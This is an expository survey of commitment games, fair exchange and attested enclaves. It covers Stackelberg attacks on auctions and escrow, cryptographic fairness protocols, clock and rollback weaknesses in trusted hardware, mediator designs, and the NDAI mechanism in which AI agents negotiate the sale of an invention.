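Computer scientists know no efficient method for solving NP-complete problems, and PSPACE-hard problems are at least as difficult. These are worst-case results, and people can solve a game as small as Chicken by hand. But in a large market with many committed agents, an owner may not be able to tell whether the program it is about to attest can be exploited.

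### How an enclave differs from a contract

An attested enclave can serve as such a contract. It runs fixed code on its owner's behalf, and other programs can make their behaviour depend on that code. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that a contract that threatens others into deploying contract X only has to check whether they deployed exactly X, which is the comparison CliqueBot makes.

A blockchain, however, runs a contract even if its creator no longer wants it to, makes the contract public, and records when it appeared. An enclave's operator can switch it off, only the parties who receive its attestation quote learn what it is running, and the quote does not show which side committed first. To bind its owner as firmly as a contract does, an enclave needs sole control of the stake and a suitable rule for what happens if it stops responding.

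### Stackelberg attacks

Designers analysing a mechanism usually assume that players can only make the moves it provides. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, argue that this analysis can fail once players deploy their own contracts. They later called a game Stackelberg resilient if letting the players commit, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged.

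Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) show in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* how a commitment can ruin an auction. In their example, three bidders compete for two identical items. They value an item at 6, 8 and 10, and know one another's valuations. The two highest bidders each get one item and pay what they bid.

1. Without commitments, the bidders with values 8 and 10 each bid just over 6, which the lowest bidder will not match. Their gains are about 2 and 4, the lowest bidder gains nothing, and the seller earns about 12.
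2. The bidder with value 10 now commits first. Its program bids two cents if both rivals commit to bidding one cent, and otherwise bids just over 6 as before.
3. If the rivals comply, the leader gets an item for two cents, and they have an equal chance of getting the other one for a cent. The lowest bidder's expected gain rises from 0 to about 3, and the middle bidder's from 2 to about 4.
4. Both therefore comply. The leader gains almost 10, and the seller earns about three cents.

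The attack works only if the bidders' valuations are fairly close together. If the lowest bidder valued an item at only 3, the middle bidder would gain 5 in the ordinary auction and would refuse a lottery worth 4. Landis and Schwartzbach extend the attack to the auction that Ethereum, a large public blockchain, uses to sell space in its blocks. If valuations are uniformly distributed, the attack very probably works as long as bidders outnumber places by less than 53%.

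Escrow schemes can be vulnerable too. In one that Landis and Schwartzbach examined, the seller publishes a hash of a digital item and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract hashes what the seller delivered and checks it against the published hash, and whoever was in the wrong loses their deposit. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 6 and each deposit is 3, so an honest sale gives the buyer 4. The seller commits to delivering the right item if the buyer commits to disputing it, and a wrong item otherwise. If the buyer agrees to dispute the right item, it loses its deposit and is left with 1. If it doesn't, it receives a wrong item and is left with 0 after a justified dispute. The buyer therefore does better by disputing the right item.

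The seller gets 6 either way, so this attack works only if, as the paper assumes, an indifferent player picks the outcome that is worse for the other side. The paper also proves that a second escrow scheme, in which an outside arbiter settles disputes, is resilient. Owners who rely on escrow to make their enclaves' outputs binding should therefore check the escrow rules for this weakness.

*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) describes how a vendor that commits first can exploit its customer. Several vendors sell the same good, which is worth 1 to the buyer, but the buyer loses a tenth of that value with each move to the next vendor. Normally the first vendor can charge no more than 0.1. By committing first, it can threaten to give the good away unless every rival charges 1. The rivals would earn nothing if it carried out the threat, so they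 lose nothing by complying. The buyer then can do no better than pay the first vendor 1. Landis and Schwartzbach consider this attack infeasible at present, partly because most blockchains offer contracts only a limited set of instructions. Enclaves run ordinary processor code, so that obstacle would not apply to them.

Players can benefit when a game is not resilient. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not resilient, because players can raise their payoffs from 1 each to 3 each by making commitments that depend on each other. The same kind of commitment makes these attacks possible.

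### Choosing among equilibria

Attestation does not help owners agree on which equilibrium to play. In Chicken, each player's minimax value is 1, because a player whose opponent refuses to yield can still get 1 by yielding. The folk theorem therefore allows payoffs of (3, 3), (5, 1), (1, 5) and many others in between.

Suppose A's owner picks the program for (3, 3), which yields to an identical copy and insists against anything else. B's owner picks a program in which A's side always yields and B's side insists half the time, which gives A an average payoff of 2 and B an average of 4. Either program would be in equilibrium with a copy of itself. But the two texts differ, so each program insists as punishment, and both owners get 0.

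When two CliqueBots with different code meet in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets a payoff of 1, as if neither could read the other's code. In Chicken, the result can be worse than having no readable code, since players who randomise in the game's symmetric equilibrium average about 1.67. Genuine attestation quotes do not prevent this, because each side correctly learns that the other is running a different program.

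If one owner visibly commits first, the risk of a mismatch disappears, because the other owner can run whatever program the first mover requires. But the first mover then chooses the terms. Remedies for this advantage therefore tend to bring back the risk of a mismatch.

### Publishing hashes before programs

The owners can restore simultaneous choice by committing to their programs before either reveals one. Each owner publishes a hash of its program's measurement combined with a long random number, which prevents the other side from hashing every likely program and looking for a match. Once both hashes are public, each owner reveals its measurement and random number, and its enclave produces a matching quote.

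The owner who reveals second can still refuse to reveal. If both have sealed programs that always insist, the second owner would rather walk away than get 0. Making the owner forfeit a deposit for not revealing can deter this, if the deposit is larger than what the owner could gain by walking away. The rules must also allow only one hash per deposit, or an owner could seal several programs and reveal the most convenient one.

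It is harder to stop an owner from giving away its own secret. A's owner can seal a program that always insists, then make A the leader again by sending B the measurement and random number before B has sealed anything. The rules could let anyone who learns the contents of a hash early cancel it, so this disclosure would let B undo A's commitment. But A could get around this with another enclave that checks the hash and attests to the measurement without releasing the random number, which B would need to cancel the hash. B would then know A's choice but be unable to undo it.

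Even when both owners keep their secrets, sealing does not tell them which program to choose. They may still reveal two programs that insist.

### A public log

The owners could instead register their measurements in a public, timestamped log that nobody can edit, such as a blockchain. If the log allows one program per deposit, A can require that B registered its program before A showed its own. This prevents the relaunch between 9:00 and 9:10.

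A log also helps avoid collisions in Chicken. Both sides can see who registered first, so a program can insist if it came first and yield if it came second. If both programs do this, the payoffs are 5 and 1 instead of 0 and 0. But the first to register gets the larger payoff, so owners have a reason to register demanding programs before they know much about the deal or each other. The log also gives a Stackelberg leader the public proof it needs that it committed first.

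### Programs that do not reward a leader

B can make leadership unprofitable by yielding only some of the time. Suppose B's program yields with probability 55% when it faces a program that always insists. The leader then averages 2.75, less than the 3 it would get if both yielded. Any probability below 60% has this effect. B also does worse against such a leader, averaging 0.55 instead of the 1 it would get by always yielding.

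The policy deters A only if A learns of it before committing. Once A has committed, B's owner would do better to switch to a program that always yields. B must therefore fix and show its program first, which moves the race to an earlier stage. Landis and Schwartzbach's results on games with several committed players support this. In one of their examples, a third player can protect the victim of a threat by committing before the attacker does. Committing last doesn't work because everyone knows that carrying out the counter-threat would by then only hurt the third player.

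A's owner can also commit without looking at B's program, in the hope that B will give in. The owners may disagree about which demands are unfair. If A's program treats a (4, 2) split as fair and B's treats anything other than (3, 3) as an attempt to exploit it, each will punish the other for behaviour that the other's owner considers reasonable. Partial yielding at least makes such a conflict less harmful than certain mutual punishment would.

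### Disclosure that depends on the other side's disclosure

Showing a program can itself harm the player who shows it, because the code or data may contain private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies players who can condition disclosure on the other side's commitments, including its commitment to disclose.

In their example, country 1 proposes to divide a territory and does not know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could avoid the war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would not risk a sneak attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right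 one. After an inspection it would know where to attack, so country 2 refuses to let inspectors in. The two countries go to war even though both would be better off with a settlement.

Conditional disclosure removes this obstacle. Country 2 reveals its information only if country 1 has committed to a fair division and to not exploiting what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for such games. The possible equilibrium payoffs are all the feasible ones that give each player, given its private information, at least what it could get if the others punished it without revealing theirs. These include every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can gain without another losing.

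If each side waits for the other to disclose first, both could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton's proof avoids this as CliqueBot does, by having each player check which commitment device the other submitted. They also adapt Oesterheld's SimulationBot, extending its ε step to disclosure as well as cooperation, and use a shared random signal to make all copies take that step together. No player can gain more than ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by deviating, where ū is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 0.01, that is about 2% of ū.

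One practical proposal is for AI agents to place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only what the agents' commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. An enclave shared by both parties could serve as this box, and could also accept both programs before revealing either.

With two separate enclaves, conditional disclosure stops B's owner from writing a reply to A's program after obtaining it without disclosing a program in return. It does not determine who commits first, because DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that the players submit their devices simultaneously and independently. They also leave open how players would agree on one outcome when several are fair and efficient. Conditional disclosure also doesn't protect B from an owner who commits first to insisting in Chicken, because that owner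 wants its program seen and will show it to anyone, whether or not they show theirs.

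## Cryptographic proofs on fair exchange between enclaves

Even when an enclave has sole control of a key, its owner can collect the other side's payment and then switch the enclave off. Fair exchange is the problem of preventing this. A protocol is fair if neither party can obtain its own output while denying the other party theirs.

*From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) contrasts fairness with a weaker guarantee called security with abort. Under fairness, a cheater can stop the computation only before learning anything from it. The weaker guarantee lets a cheater learn the result, but nothing more, and then stop. Standard cryptography can give every joint computation security with abort, but it can give every computation fairness only if most of the parties are honest, which nobody can assume when there are only two.

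### Why the first to finish can cheat

Suppose A and B toss a coin by exchanging messages, and A can work out the result one message before B. A wants heads, so it carries on if the result is heads and stops replying if it is tails. If A stops, B has to toss a coin of its own. B then ends up with heads three quarters of the time.

Using more messages reduces A's influence but can't eliminate it. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that in any protocol with r rounds, a cheater can bias the coin by at least an amount on the order of 1/r. If the coin only decides who wins a prize, the parties can agree that whoever stops early loses, so neither gains by stopping. That rule doesn't help when both sides want the output itself, such as a secret or a signed contract.

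Pass and colleagues describe a well-known argument about contract signing that works backwards from the last message. Suppose a fair protocol lets A and B exchange signatures, and A sends the last message. A already has everything it needs by then, so it could stop without sending that message. Fairness requires that B can still obtain A's signature, so the last message was unnecessary. The same reasoning removes the message before it, and so on, until the parties are exchanging signatures without communicating, which is impossible.

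### The model of attested execution

Pass and colleagues (2017) asked how far attested hardware changes these results. In their model, a processor offers its operator two operations:

- **Install** loads a program into a new enclave and returns a random identifier for it.
- **Resume** runs the enclave on a new input, using whatever it has kept in memory from earlier runs. It returns the output with a signature over the identifier, the program and the output.

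Every processor in the model signs with the same key. This represents anonymous attestation in Intel's SGX, which shows that some genuine processor produced a signature but not which one. The operator decides when to call resume and whether to pass on the output, but cannot restore the enclave's memory to an earlier state.

Pass and colleagues prove that an enclave's memory lets a client give a server a hidden program that keeps a secret record between uses. For example, a hospital could let analysts query a patient database until they exhaust a privacy budget, after which the program stops answering. Software alone cannot do this, even with perfect methods for hiding code, and neither can hardware tokens without memory.

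Their results for two parties depend on who has a processor and whether it contains a trusted clock.

| Equipment | Composable private computation | Fair computation of any function | Fair coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secure processors | Only with extra setup | No | No |
| One party has a processor with a clock | Only with extra setup | No | Yes, with extra setup |
| Both have processors without clocks | Yes | No | No |
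| Both have processors with clocks | Yes | Yes, but a cheater can finish in half the time | Yes |

### Composable security

To define security, cryptographers imagine a trusted person who privately takes both parties' inputs and hands back the results. A protocol is composably secure if no attacker can tell it apart from this arrangement, even while other protocols run at the same time. Agents need this stronger property because one processor and one signing key serve many deals, and a signature from one deal might be usable in another.

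If both parties have processors, the protocol is short:

1. The two enclaves check each other's attestations and agree on a secret key.
2. Each enclave encrypts its owner's input with the key, and the owner sends the result to the other side.
3. Each enclave decrypts the other input, computes the joint result and gives it to its owner.

The security proof requires an odd addition to the program. Each enclave accepts an optional extra value and, if it receives one, signs and returns that value in place of the true result. Honest owners leave it blank. A dishonest owner can deceive only itself with it, because each owner reads the result from its own enclave. But a signature from this program doesn't prove to an outsider that the result is true. A ledger that paid out on such signatures would be easy to defraud, so agents that need signed moves need a different program.

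Composable security fails if B has no secure processor. A's enclave has to send B an attestation, which B can show to others as evidence that someone with a secure processor took part. An exchange through the imaginary trusted third party would leave no such evidence. If B also has a secure processor, the attestation is no longer useful as evidence, because B could have produced the same anonymous signature itself. The security proof therefore also doesn't apply to hardware whose signatures identify the individual chip.

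Extra setup can solve the problem. A trusted body, possibly the hardware maker, offers each party an identity key that honest parties never request. A's side then proves to B that it holds either a valid attestation or B's identity key, without revealing which. This convinces B that A's side holds a valid attestation, but B cannot use the proof to convince anyone else, since B could have requested the key and produced the proof itself.

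Many agents will not care about this kind of deniability, and some will want a public record of the deal. Deniability matters more in confidential negotiations, where merely having taken part could be damaging.

### Halving the time to release

Cleve's result still applies to two enclaves without clocks. They can compute the output in secret, but they eventually have to release it to their owners, who control every message between the enclaves.

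Clocks do not solve this if the enclaves simply agree to release the result at noon. Each enclave would need to know that the other had received everything it needed, and an owner could block the final confirmation. One enclave would then release at noon and the other would not. Pass and colleagues instead have the enclaves bring the release time forward gradually:

1. Each owner gives its input to its own enclave. The enclaves exchange the inputs over an encrypted channel, so both can compute the result.
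2. Each enclave withholds the result and sets its release for round 2^λ, where λ is a number that determines the protocol's level of security.
3. In each turn, the enclaves send each other an encrypted acknowledgement. An enclave that receives one halves its release time.
4. If nobody interferes, both enclaves release the result after λ turns.

With λ = 10, the release time starts at round 1,024. After five turns, both enclaves are due to release at round 32. In the sixth turn, A's owner lets B's acknowledgement reach A but blocks A's acknowledgement to B. A's release moves to round 16 while B's stays at 32, so B waits until round 32 at most, twice as long as A.

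In practice, λ has to be much larger than 10. Otherwise A's owner could accept B's input, never send its own, and collect the result after 1,024 rounds while B gets nothing. If λ is 40 and each round takes a second, A's owner would have to wait about 35,000 years. To gain a useful lead, the cheater has to let the protocol continue, which also brings B's release forward. A cheater who wants the result an hour before B has to wait about an hour for it.

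For agents, the joint result can be a pair of signed moves, such as payments. The enclaves' program releases both payments if each side's measurement is on the other's allowlist, and otherwise releases neither. An owner can't make the other side cooperate alone by withholding a quote from its own enclave. The delay does little harm if the funds are locked and the payments stay valid, since B's payment is worth as much at round 32 as at round 16.

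The delay does more harm if the output is a secret whose value depends on learning it first. Choudhuri, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in an Unfair World*, object that the cheater chooses the length of the delay, which could be minutes or hours. Bayreuther, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden ∆-fairness*, give the example of two traders who compare their analyses before deciding whether to buy a stock. A trader who stops the protocol at the right moment gets the result before the market closes, and the other gets it afterwards.

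Any known deadline has this weakness, because the cheater can stop when the deadline falls between the two release times. Those times are 16 and 32 for a deadline at round 20, and 64 and 128 for one at round 100. A payment that expires therefore needs some other protection.

Bayreuther and colleagues address this by hiding the schedule from the owners. The enclaves secretly draw the starting delay and the rate at which it falls, and toss a coin to decide which side gets a one-step head start. If the honest party has the head start, cheating only brings the cheater level. In their example, each acknowledgement cuts the delay to a quarter of its previous length, and only one stopping point lets the cheater trade before the deadline while the honest party misses it. Stopping a round earlier makes both miss it, and stopping a round later lets both trade. The cheater may sometimes guess the right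 point, but it can no longer plan when to stop for a profit.

### A clock on one side only

If only A has an enclave with a clock, nothing can make B wait, because B can set its software's clock forward and immediately compute anything it was supposed to learn later.

Pass and colleagues use this to revive the argument that removes messages one at a time. Whenever B is the one that stops, B has the result within the protocol's normal running time, so fairness requires A to get it soon afterwards. The permitted delay therefore doesn't grow as messages are removed, and the argument again ends with a protocol that has no messages. When both sides have clocks, each removed message lengthens the permitted delay. After many removals, the delay is too long for the argument to rule anything out, which is why the halving protocol can exist.

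A fair coin toss needs only one processor with a clock. Suppose A has it:

1. A's enclave sets up an encrypted channel to B and tosses a coin.
2. It sends B the coin in round 3.
3. It shows A the coin in round 4.
4. If B has received nothing by the end of round 3, B tosses its own coin.

A can block the message, but it has to decide before seeing the coin, so it cannot block only the results it dislikes. B sees the coin first but cannot change what A's enclave will show. This method could provide the shared coin for the game in which two players prefer different meeting places. In that game, blocking the coin only makes the players more likely to miss each other, so A has no reason to do it.

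### A public record in place of clocks

Choudhuri and colleagues avoid the clocks and the factor of two by using a public bulletin board. Anyone can read the board and post to it, nobody can erase a post, and each post comes with an unforgeable proof of publication. A blockchain or a public log of website certificates could serve as the board.

1. The two enclaves attest to each other and agree on a secret key.
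2. Each party picks a random token. The parties then run an ordinary, possibly unfair, protocol that gives them the result encrypted under the enclaves' key, together with a fingerprint of each token.
3. They exchange tokens and check them against the fingerprints.
4. Each enclave decrypts the result only if it receives proof that both tokens appeared on the board within an agreed period.

If A stops during step 2, it may hold the encrypted result but not B's token. If A takes B's token in step 3 and withholds its own, it still has to post both tokens on the board to decrypt the result. B can then read them there and decrypt its own copy. Without the agreed period, A could wait to post the tokens until B had stopped checking the board.

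If both parties are honest, they can decrypt without the board by swapping shares of a second key in an optional extra step. The board remains available if one of them stops halfway.

This gives full fairness rather than a limit on the cheater's lead, but it depends on the board, which B must be able to read throughout the agreed period. On a blockchain secured by computational puzzles, the proof of publication is a set of solved puzzles, which a cheater with enough time could solve in private. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest having the enclave demand the proof within a limited time, which again requires a clock.

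The ordinary protocol in step 2 must also guarantee correct results. Bayreuther and colleagues cite a later attack that exploited the lack of this guarantee in an existing fair protocol. For instance, if A can give B a corrupted ciphertext, B can find both tokens on the board and still have nothing useful to decrypt.

Parties on separate private blockchains may have no shared bulletin board. *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* (Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this case.

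### Payment for a digital result

A sale is easier to make fair than a general computation because a blockchain can hold the money. In *Airtnt* (Al-Bassam, Król and colleagues, 2018), a buyer pays a seller to run a program in the seller's enclave.

1. The buyer deposits money in a smart contract with an expiry date.
2. The seller's enclave runs the program, encrypts the result with a fresh key, and attests to the encrypted result and a hash of the key.
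3. The buyer checks the attestation and signs a payment that the seller can collect only by revealing the key with that hash.
4. The seller sends the buyer the key, or reveals it to the contract when collecting the money. Either way, the buyer can decrypt the result.

If the seller disappears, the buyer recovers the deposit after the expiry date. If the buyer disappears before signing, the seller is not paid for the work. Al-Bassam and colleagues limit this loss by dividing long jobs into stages, with a payment after each one. Smaller stages reduce the risk but slow the job down. In their prototype, a simulation of 1,000 steps ran about ten times faster with 200 steps per payment than with 10.

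The buyer needs no enclave, and the seller's enclave needs no clock. This is consistent with the theorem about one-sided hardware because the blockchain acts as a third party that holds the deposit and enforces the deadline. The security proofs are informal and assume the blockchain processes the seller's claim before the contract expires. The method also covers only goods that an enclave can encrypt and check. For example, an attestation can show that a certain program produced a file, but it can't show that a parcel contains the right item.

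*ECHO* (2024) applies enclaves to payments and to swaps between different blockchains. Its exchange protocol takes three messages and needs no trusted third party, whereas an earlier theorem put the minimum without a third party at four. Enclaves make the shorter protocol possible, although their hosts can still intercept their communication.

### Clocks on real hardware

Pass and colleagues wrote in 2017 that SGX offers a trusted clock. But Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *TriHaRd*, place SGX's time source outside the part of the system that an enclave can trust. They describe the following protections:

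| Product | How an enclave reads the time | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| First-generation SGX | It asks untrusted software to read the processor's time counter | Return a false value |
| SGX2 | It reads the counter directly | Interrupt the enclave and change the counter before it resumes |
| Intel TDX | It reads a virtual counter | An attempt to shift the counter triggers an error when the virtual machine resumes |
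| AMD SEV-SNP with SecureTSC | It reads a protected counter that rises steadily | Changes by the host do not affect it |

TDX and SEV-SNP therefore come closest to providing the clock that the theorems assume, but they require trusting more software because each enclave contains a whole virtual machine.

The halving protocol mainly needs protection against clocks that run fast, because a cheater who slows its own clock only delays its own result. If a cheater can jump its clock forward, it can stop after the first turn and get the result at once, while the honest party waits for a release that in practice will never come.

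A moderately fast clock does limited damage. Bettinger and colleagues report that an attacker can misconfigure a separate security chip, which some systems use as a time source, to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. With the clock 32.5% fast, a cheater due to receive the result at round 16 would get it at about round 12, while the honest party would still get it at round 32. This would raise the cheater's advantage from a factor of 2 to about 2.65.

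TriHaRd gives SGX2 enclaves a more reliable clock by having a cluster of them check their clocks against one another and an outside time server. Each enclave also raises an alarm if its counter has jumped too far during an interruption. TriHaRd replaces a design that let a single compromised machine push honest machines' clocks far into the future. It works as long as operators who cheat control fewer than half of the machines. Two owners with one machine each cannot meet that condition, so they would need other people's machines as well.

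The enclaves could also do without a local clock if both trust an outside server to sign the current time. Each enclave would release its result only after receiving a signed time later than its release time. An owner can delay that message but cannot get it early. The server would not need any information about the deal.

### Leaks from an enclave

Pass and colleagues also consider enclaves that leak everything except the processor's signing key. Two parties, A and B, can still use such processors to make binding commitments. A's enclave fixes a value that A cannot change later, and B does not see it until A opens the commitment. Two agents can therefore each commit to a program before either reveals its choice.

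Fair exchange depends on each enclave keeping secrets from its owner as well as running the right code. Without that secrecy, each owner in the halving protocol would see the result inside its own enclave long before the release time. In the bulletin-board protocol, each owner could read the enclaves' key and decrypt the result without posting anything.

### Rewound and copied enclaves

The model assumes that an enclave's memory can't return to an earlier state. Real enclaves often save their state to disk in encrypted form to survive a restart, and the operator may be able to supply an old copy when the enclave starts again. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments*, warn that these rollback attacks can be catastrophic for programs that rely on their memory, such as one that limits the number of password attempts. The hospital's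 privacy budget would be vulnerable too, because the operator could reset it after each set of queries by loading an old copy.

Rewinding would also break the privacy of the two-party protocol. Suppose A learns from the joint computation only whether its bid reaches B's secret minimum price, a whole number from 1 to 1,024. A's owner saves the enclave's state before entering a bid, learns the answer, restores the saved state and enters a different bid. The enclave can still decrypt B's price because the key has not changed. The program rejects any ciphertext it has already processed, but restoring the saved state erases its record of B's ciphertext. A's owner can halve the range with each bid and find the exact price in ten attempts, while B believes it has answered one question.

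Copying an enclave partway through a deal has the same effect, since each copy can receive a different bid. Starting a new enclave with the same program does not, because in the model each new enclave has its own identifier and would have to agree on a new key with B.

Martinico and Kohlweiss say in *AGATE* that it is unclear whether any real TEE can provide everything the 2017 model assumes. They cite a protocol that is secure in the model but loses confidentiality when an attacker can rewind the enclave. Their framework makes designers state which features an enclave can use, which attacks its operator can carry out, and what its attestations contain. A proof can then cover a weaker TEE directly, or an additional protocol can supply what that TEE lacks so that an existing proof still applies. *AGATE* sketches the second approach for rewinding, using storage that the operator cannot roll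 back.

A public ledger can provide such storage, as Li and colleagues note. The enclave records each new state there and refuses to load an older one, but every important step then has to wait for the ledger. An enclave could instead keep the whole deal in memory and abandon it after a restart. This prevents the operator from loading an old state, but a power cut ends the deal, and if the enclave held the only key to its owner's funds, those funds are lost too. The enclave can safely save the key because it never changes, but saving the record of which payments it has already signed is unsafe unless the enclave has some way to tell that the record is current.

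## One shared enclave or two attesting enclaves

A and B can play the Prisoner's Dilemma inside one shared enclave or in two enclaves that attest to each other. If both agents run inside one enclave, no messages have to pass between machines while it computes the outcome. With two enclaves, each owner controls one end of the exchange, so they need clocks or a public board to make it fair.

With an enclave each, they rely on mutual attestation and allowlists, and the two moves leave the two machines separately.

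With a mediator enclave, A and B read the source code of one program and check one quote. The machine that runs the enclave may belong to either of them or to a third party. Each then sends the mediator an input over an encrypted channel. The input can be a whole program. The mediator then shows each program the other's text, runs both and collects their moves, much like Tennenholtz's shared computer. The input can also be a short message that authorises the mediator to play for its sender. The mediator releases both moves together, for example in a blockchain transaction that makes both payments or neither.

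### Playing for those who delegate

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of mediators that play on behalf of others. Players can decline to use the mediator and make their own moves. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the formal definition. Each player may send the mediator a message, and those who do form a coalition. For every possible coalition, the mediator has a fixed joint strategy, which can be a lottery over combinations of moves. If these strategies make it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, the result is a mediated equilibrium.

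In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone:

| | B delegates | B cooperates itself | B defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A cooperates itself | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects itself | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets at least as much by delegating as by defecting, whatever B does, and gets more if B also delegates. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by delegating alone.

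This mediator needs only one kind of message, "play for me". Monderer and Tennenholtz call such a mediator minimal and prove that minimal mediators can implement every mediated equilibrium. This is useful for enclaves because a program that accepts one kind of message is easier to audit than one that negotiates. They also prove that symmetric games always have a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff.

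Punishing a player who stays away requires no sacrifice here, because defecting is the best reply anyway. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a restaurant reservation game where punishment hurts the other players too. The mediator punishes a player who books independently by sending everyone else to the same restaurant, which spoils the evening for all of them.

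### Commitment devices without a mediator

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) studies players who each choose a commitment device, such as a lawyer, a contract or a program. In its example, a divorcing couple face Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, and each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer gives the same payoffs as delegating does in the table above.

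A device in their model responds to the other side's device, not to the move that device produces. Without this rule, commitments can contradict each other. For example, if two shops both promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. An allowlist follows the rule because it checks the other program's measurement, not its output.

Unlike Tennenholtz's, their theorem covers outcomes that need a shared coin. Suppose two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, they get nothing. If their programs randomise independently and fight with the same probability, each player can average at most 3.125, which happens when that probability is 5/8. A mediator can toss one coin to decide who fights, which gives each player 5 on average.

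Kalai and colleagues reach the same payoffs without a mediator:

1. Each player's device names a target lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move.
2. If both devices name the same lottery, they add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. For instance, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. The devices use the result as the coin. Below 0.5, A fights and B relinquishes, and otherwise they do the reverse.
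4. If the lotteries differ, each device plays its fallback move, which holds the other player to its minimax value.

If B picks its number uniformly at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever A picks. A can cheat only by seeing B's number first, so two enclaves would have to exchange sealed numbers before opening either. In a two-player game, two enclaves that take this precaution can sustain every payoff that a mediator can.

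Dafoe and colleagues make a similar point about commitments in general, noting that a set of conditional promises, one from each party, can be equivalent to a joint agreement. They add that most conditional commitments in society may be joint agreements, probably because a conditional promise is hard to make alone.

In both designs, the owners still have to agree on terms. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect ordinary conversation to solve it. That is plausible for a house sale but less so when the two owners want different splits.

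The designs differ more in what they reveal. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. With a mediator, both sides need to see only the mediator's code.

### Selling an invention

Secrecy matters most when the secret is what the parties are trading. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor who wants to sell an idea to an investor. The investor won't pay before seeing the idea and has no need to pay afterwards, which economists call a hold-up problem.

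Let ω be the invention's value with the buyer's investment. Alone, the seller can realise only a fraction α₀ of it. If the seller reveals a part worth ω̂, the payoffs are:

| | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays price P | P + α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ − P |
| Buyer takes the idea without paying | α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ |

The buyer does better by not paying, whatever the price. The seller therefore reveals nothing and gets α₀ω, and the buyer gets 0.

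Now suppose both sides send AI agents into a mediator enclave:

1. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
2. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over a price.
3. If both agents accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
4. If either agent leaves or time runs out, the enclave deletes everything.

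Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from the deal equally. The gain is (1 − α₀)ω, so the price is

P = α₀ω + ½(1 − α₀)ω = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

Suppose an invention is worth $8 million, and the seller could realise 40% of that, or $3.2 million, without the buyer. The price is $5.6 million, which leaves each side $2.4 million better off than without the enclave. The seller reveals everything, because holding something back would lower the price.

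*NDAI* presents this as the unique equilibrium. Strictly, mutual refusal to use the enclave is another, since delegating alone doesn't change a party's payoff. The result also requires the buyer's agent to judge an invention's value by inspecting it, which is easier for software than for a drug that needs a clinical trial.

#### When agents make mistakes

The buyer's agent may miscalculate and offer too much or too little. To limit the damage, the seller's agent rejects any offer below θω, and the buyer's budget caps what its agent can pay. If an invention is equally likely to be worth any amount up to $10 million and θ is 0.7, the cap is $7 million, the correct price for the most valuable invention.

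For the $8 million invention, an offer $2 million too high exceeds the cap, so the buyer pays $7 million and still gains $1 million. An offer $500,000 too low ends the deal, although the seller would have preferred $5.1 million to its $3.2 million alternative. A lower acceptance threshold would let such deals go through but would also encourage low offers. The cap gives the buyer little protection on cheap inventions. If one is worth $3 million and the agent offers $3 million too much, the buyer pays $5.1 million and loses $2.1 million.

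Stephenson and colleagues calculate how large the errors can be before the buyer loses money on average. With θ at 0.6 and errors spread evenly around zero, the limit is $4 million in either direction without a cap and $6 million with one. With θ at 0.7, the limits are $3 million and about $3.6 million, so the cap helps less when the seller has a stronger alternative.

"NDAI Agreements" calls the mechanism "surprisingly robust", partly because of a case where errors range up to 2θ, which is more than the value of any invention. The buyer's average payoff in that case, as a fraction of the largest possible value, is (6 − 11θ)/24, which is positive if θ is below 6/11. But θ is at least 1/2 in the paper's bargaining model, so the payoff is positive only when the seller could realise less than an eleventh of the invention's value alone. The model also treats errors as random noise, whereas a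 language model that reads the other side's messages might make mistakes because the other side provoked them. Experiments have since placed language models in NDAI settings.

The buyer can also use the budget as a commitment. If it gives its agent only $3.5 million, the seller of the $8 million invention must choose between $3.5 million and the $3.2 million it could earn alone. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the seller could reveal only part of the invention, and that the buyer would lose any seller whose alternative exceeds the budget.

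#### How valuable a secret an enclave can protect

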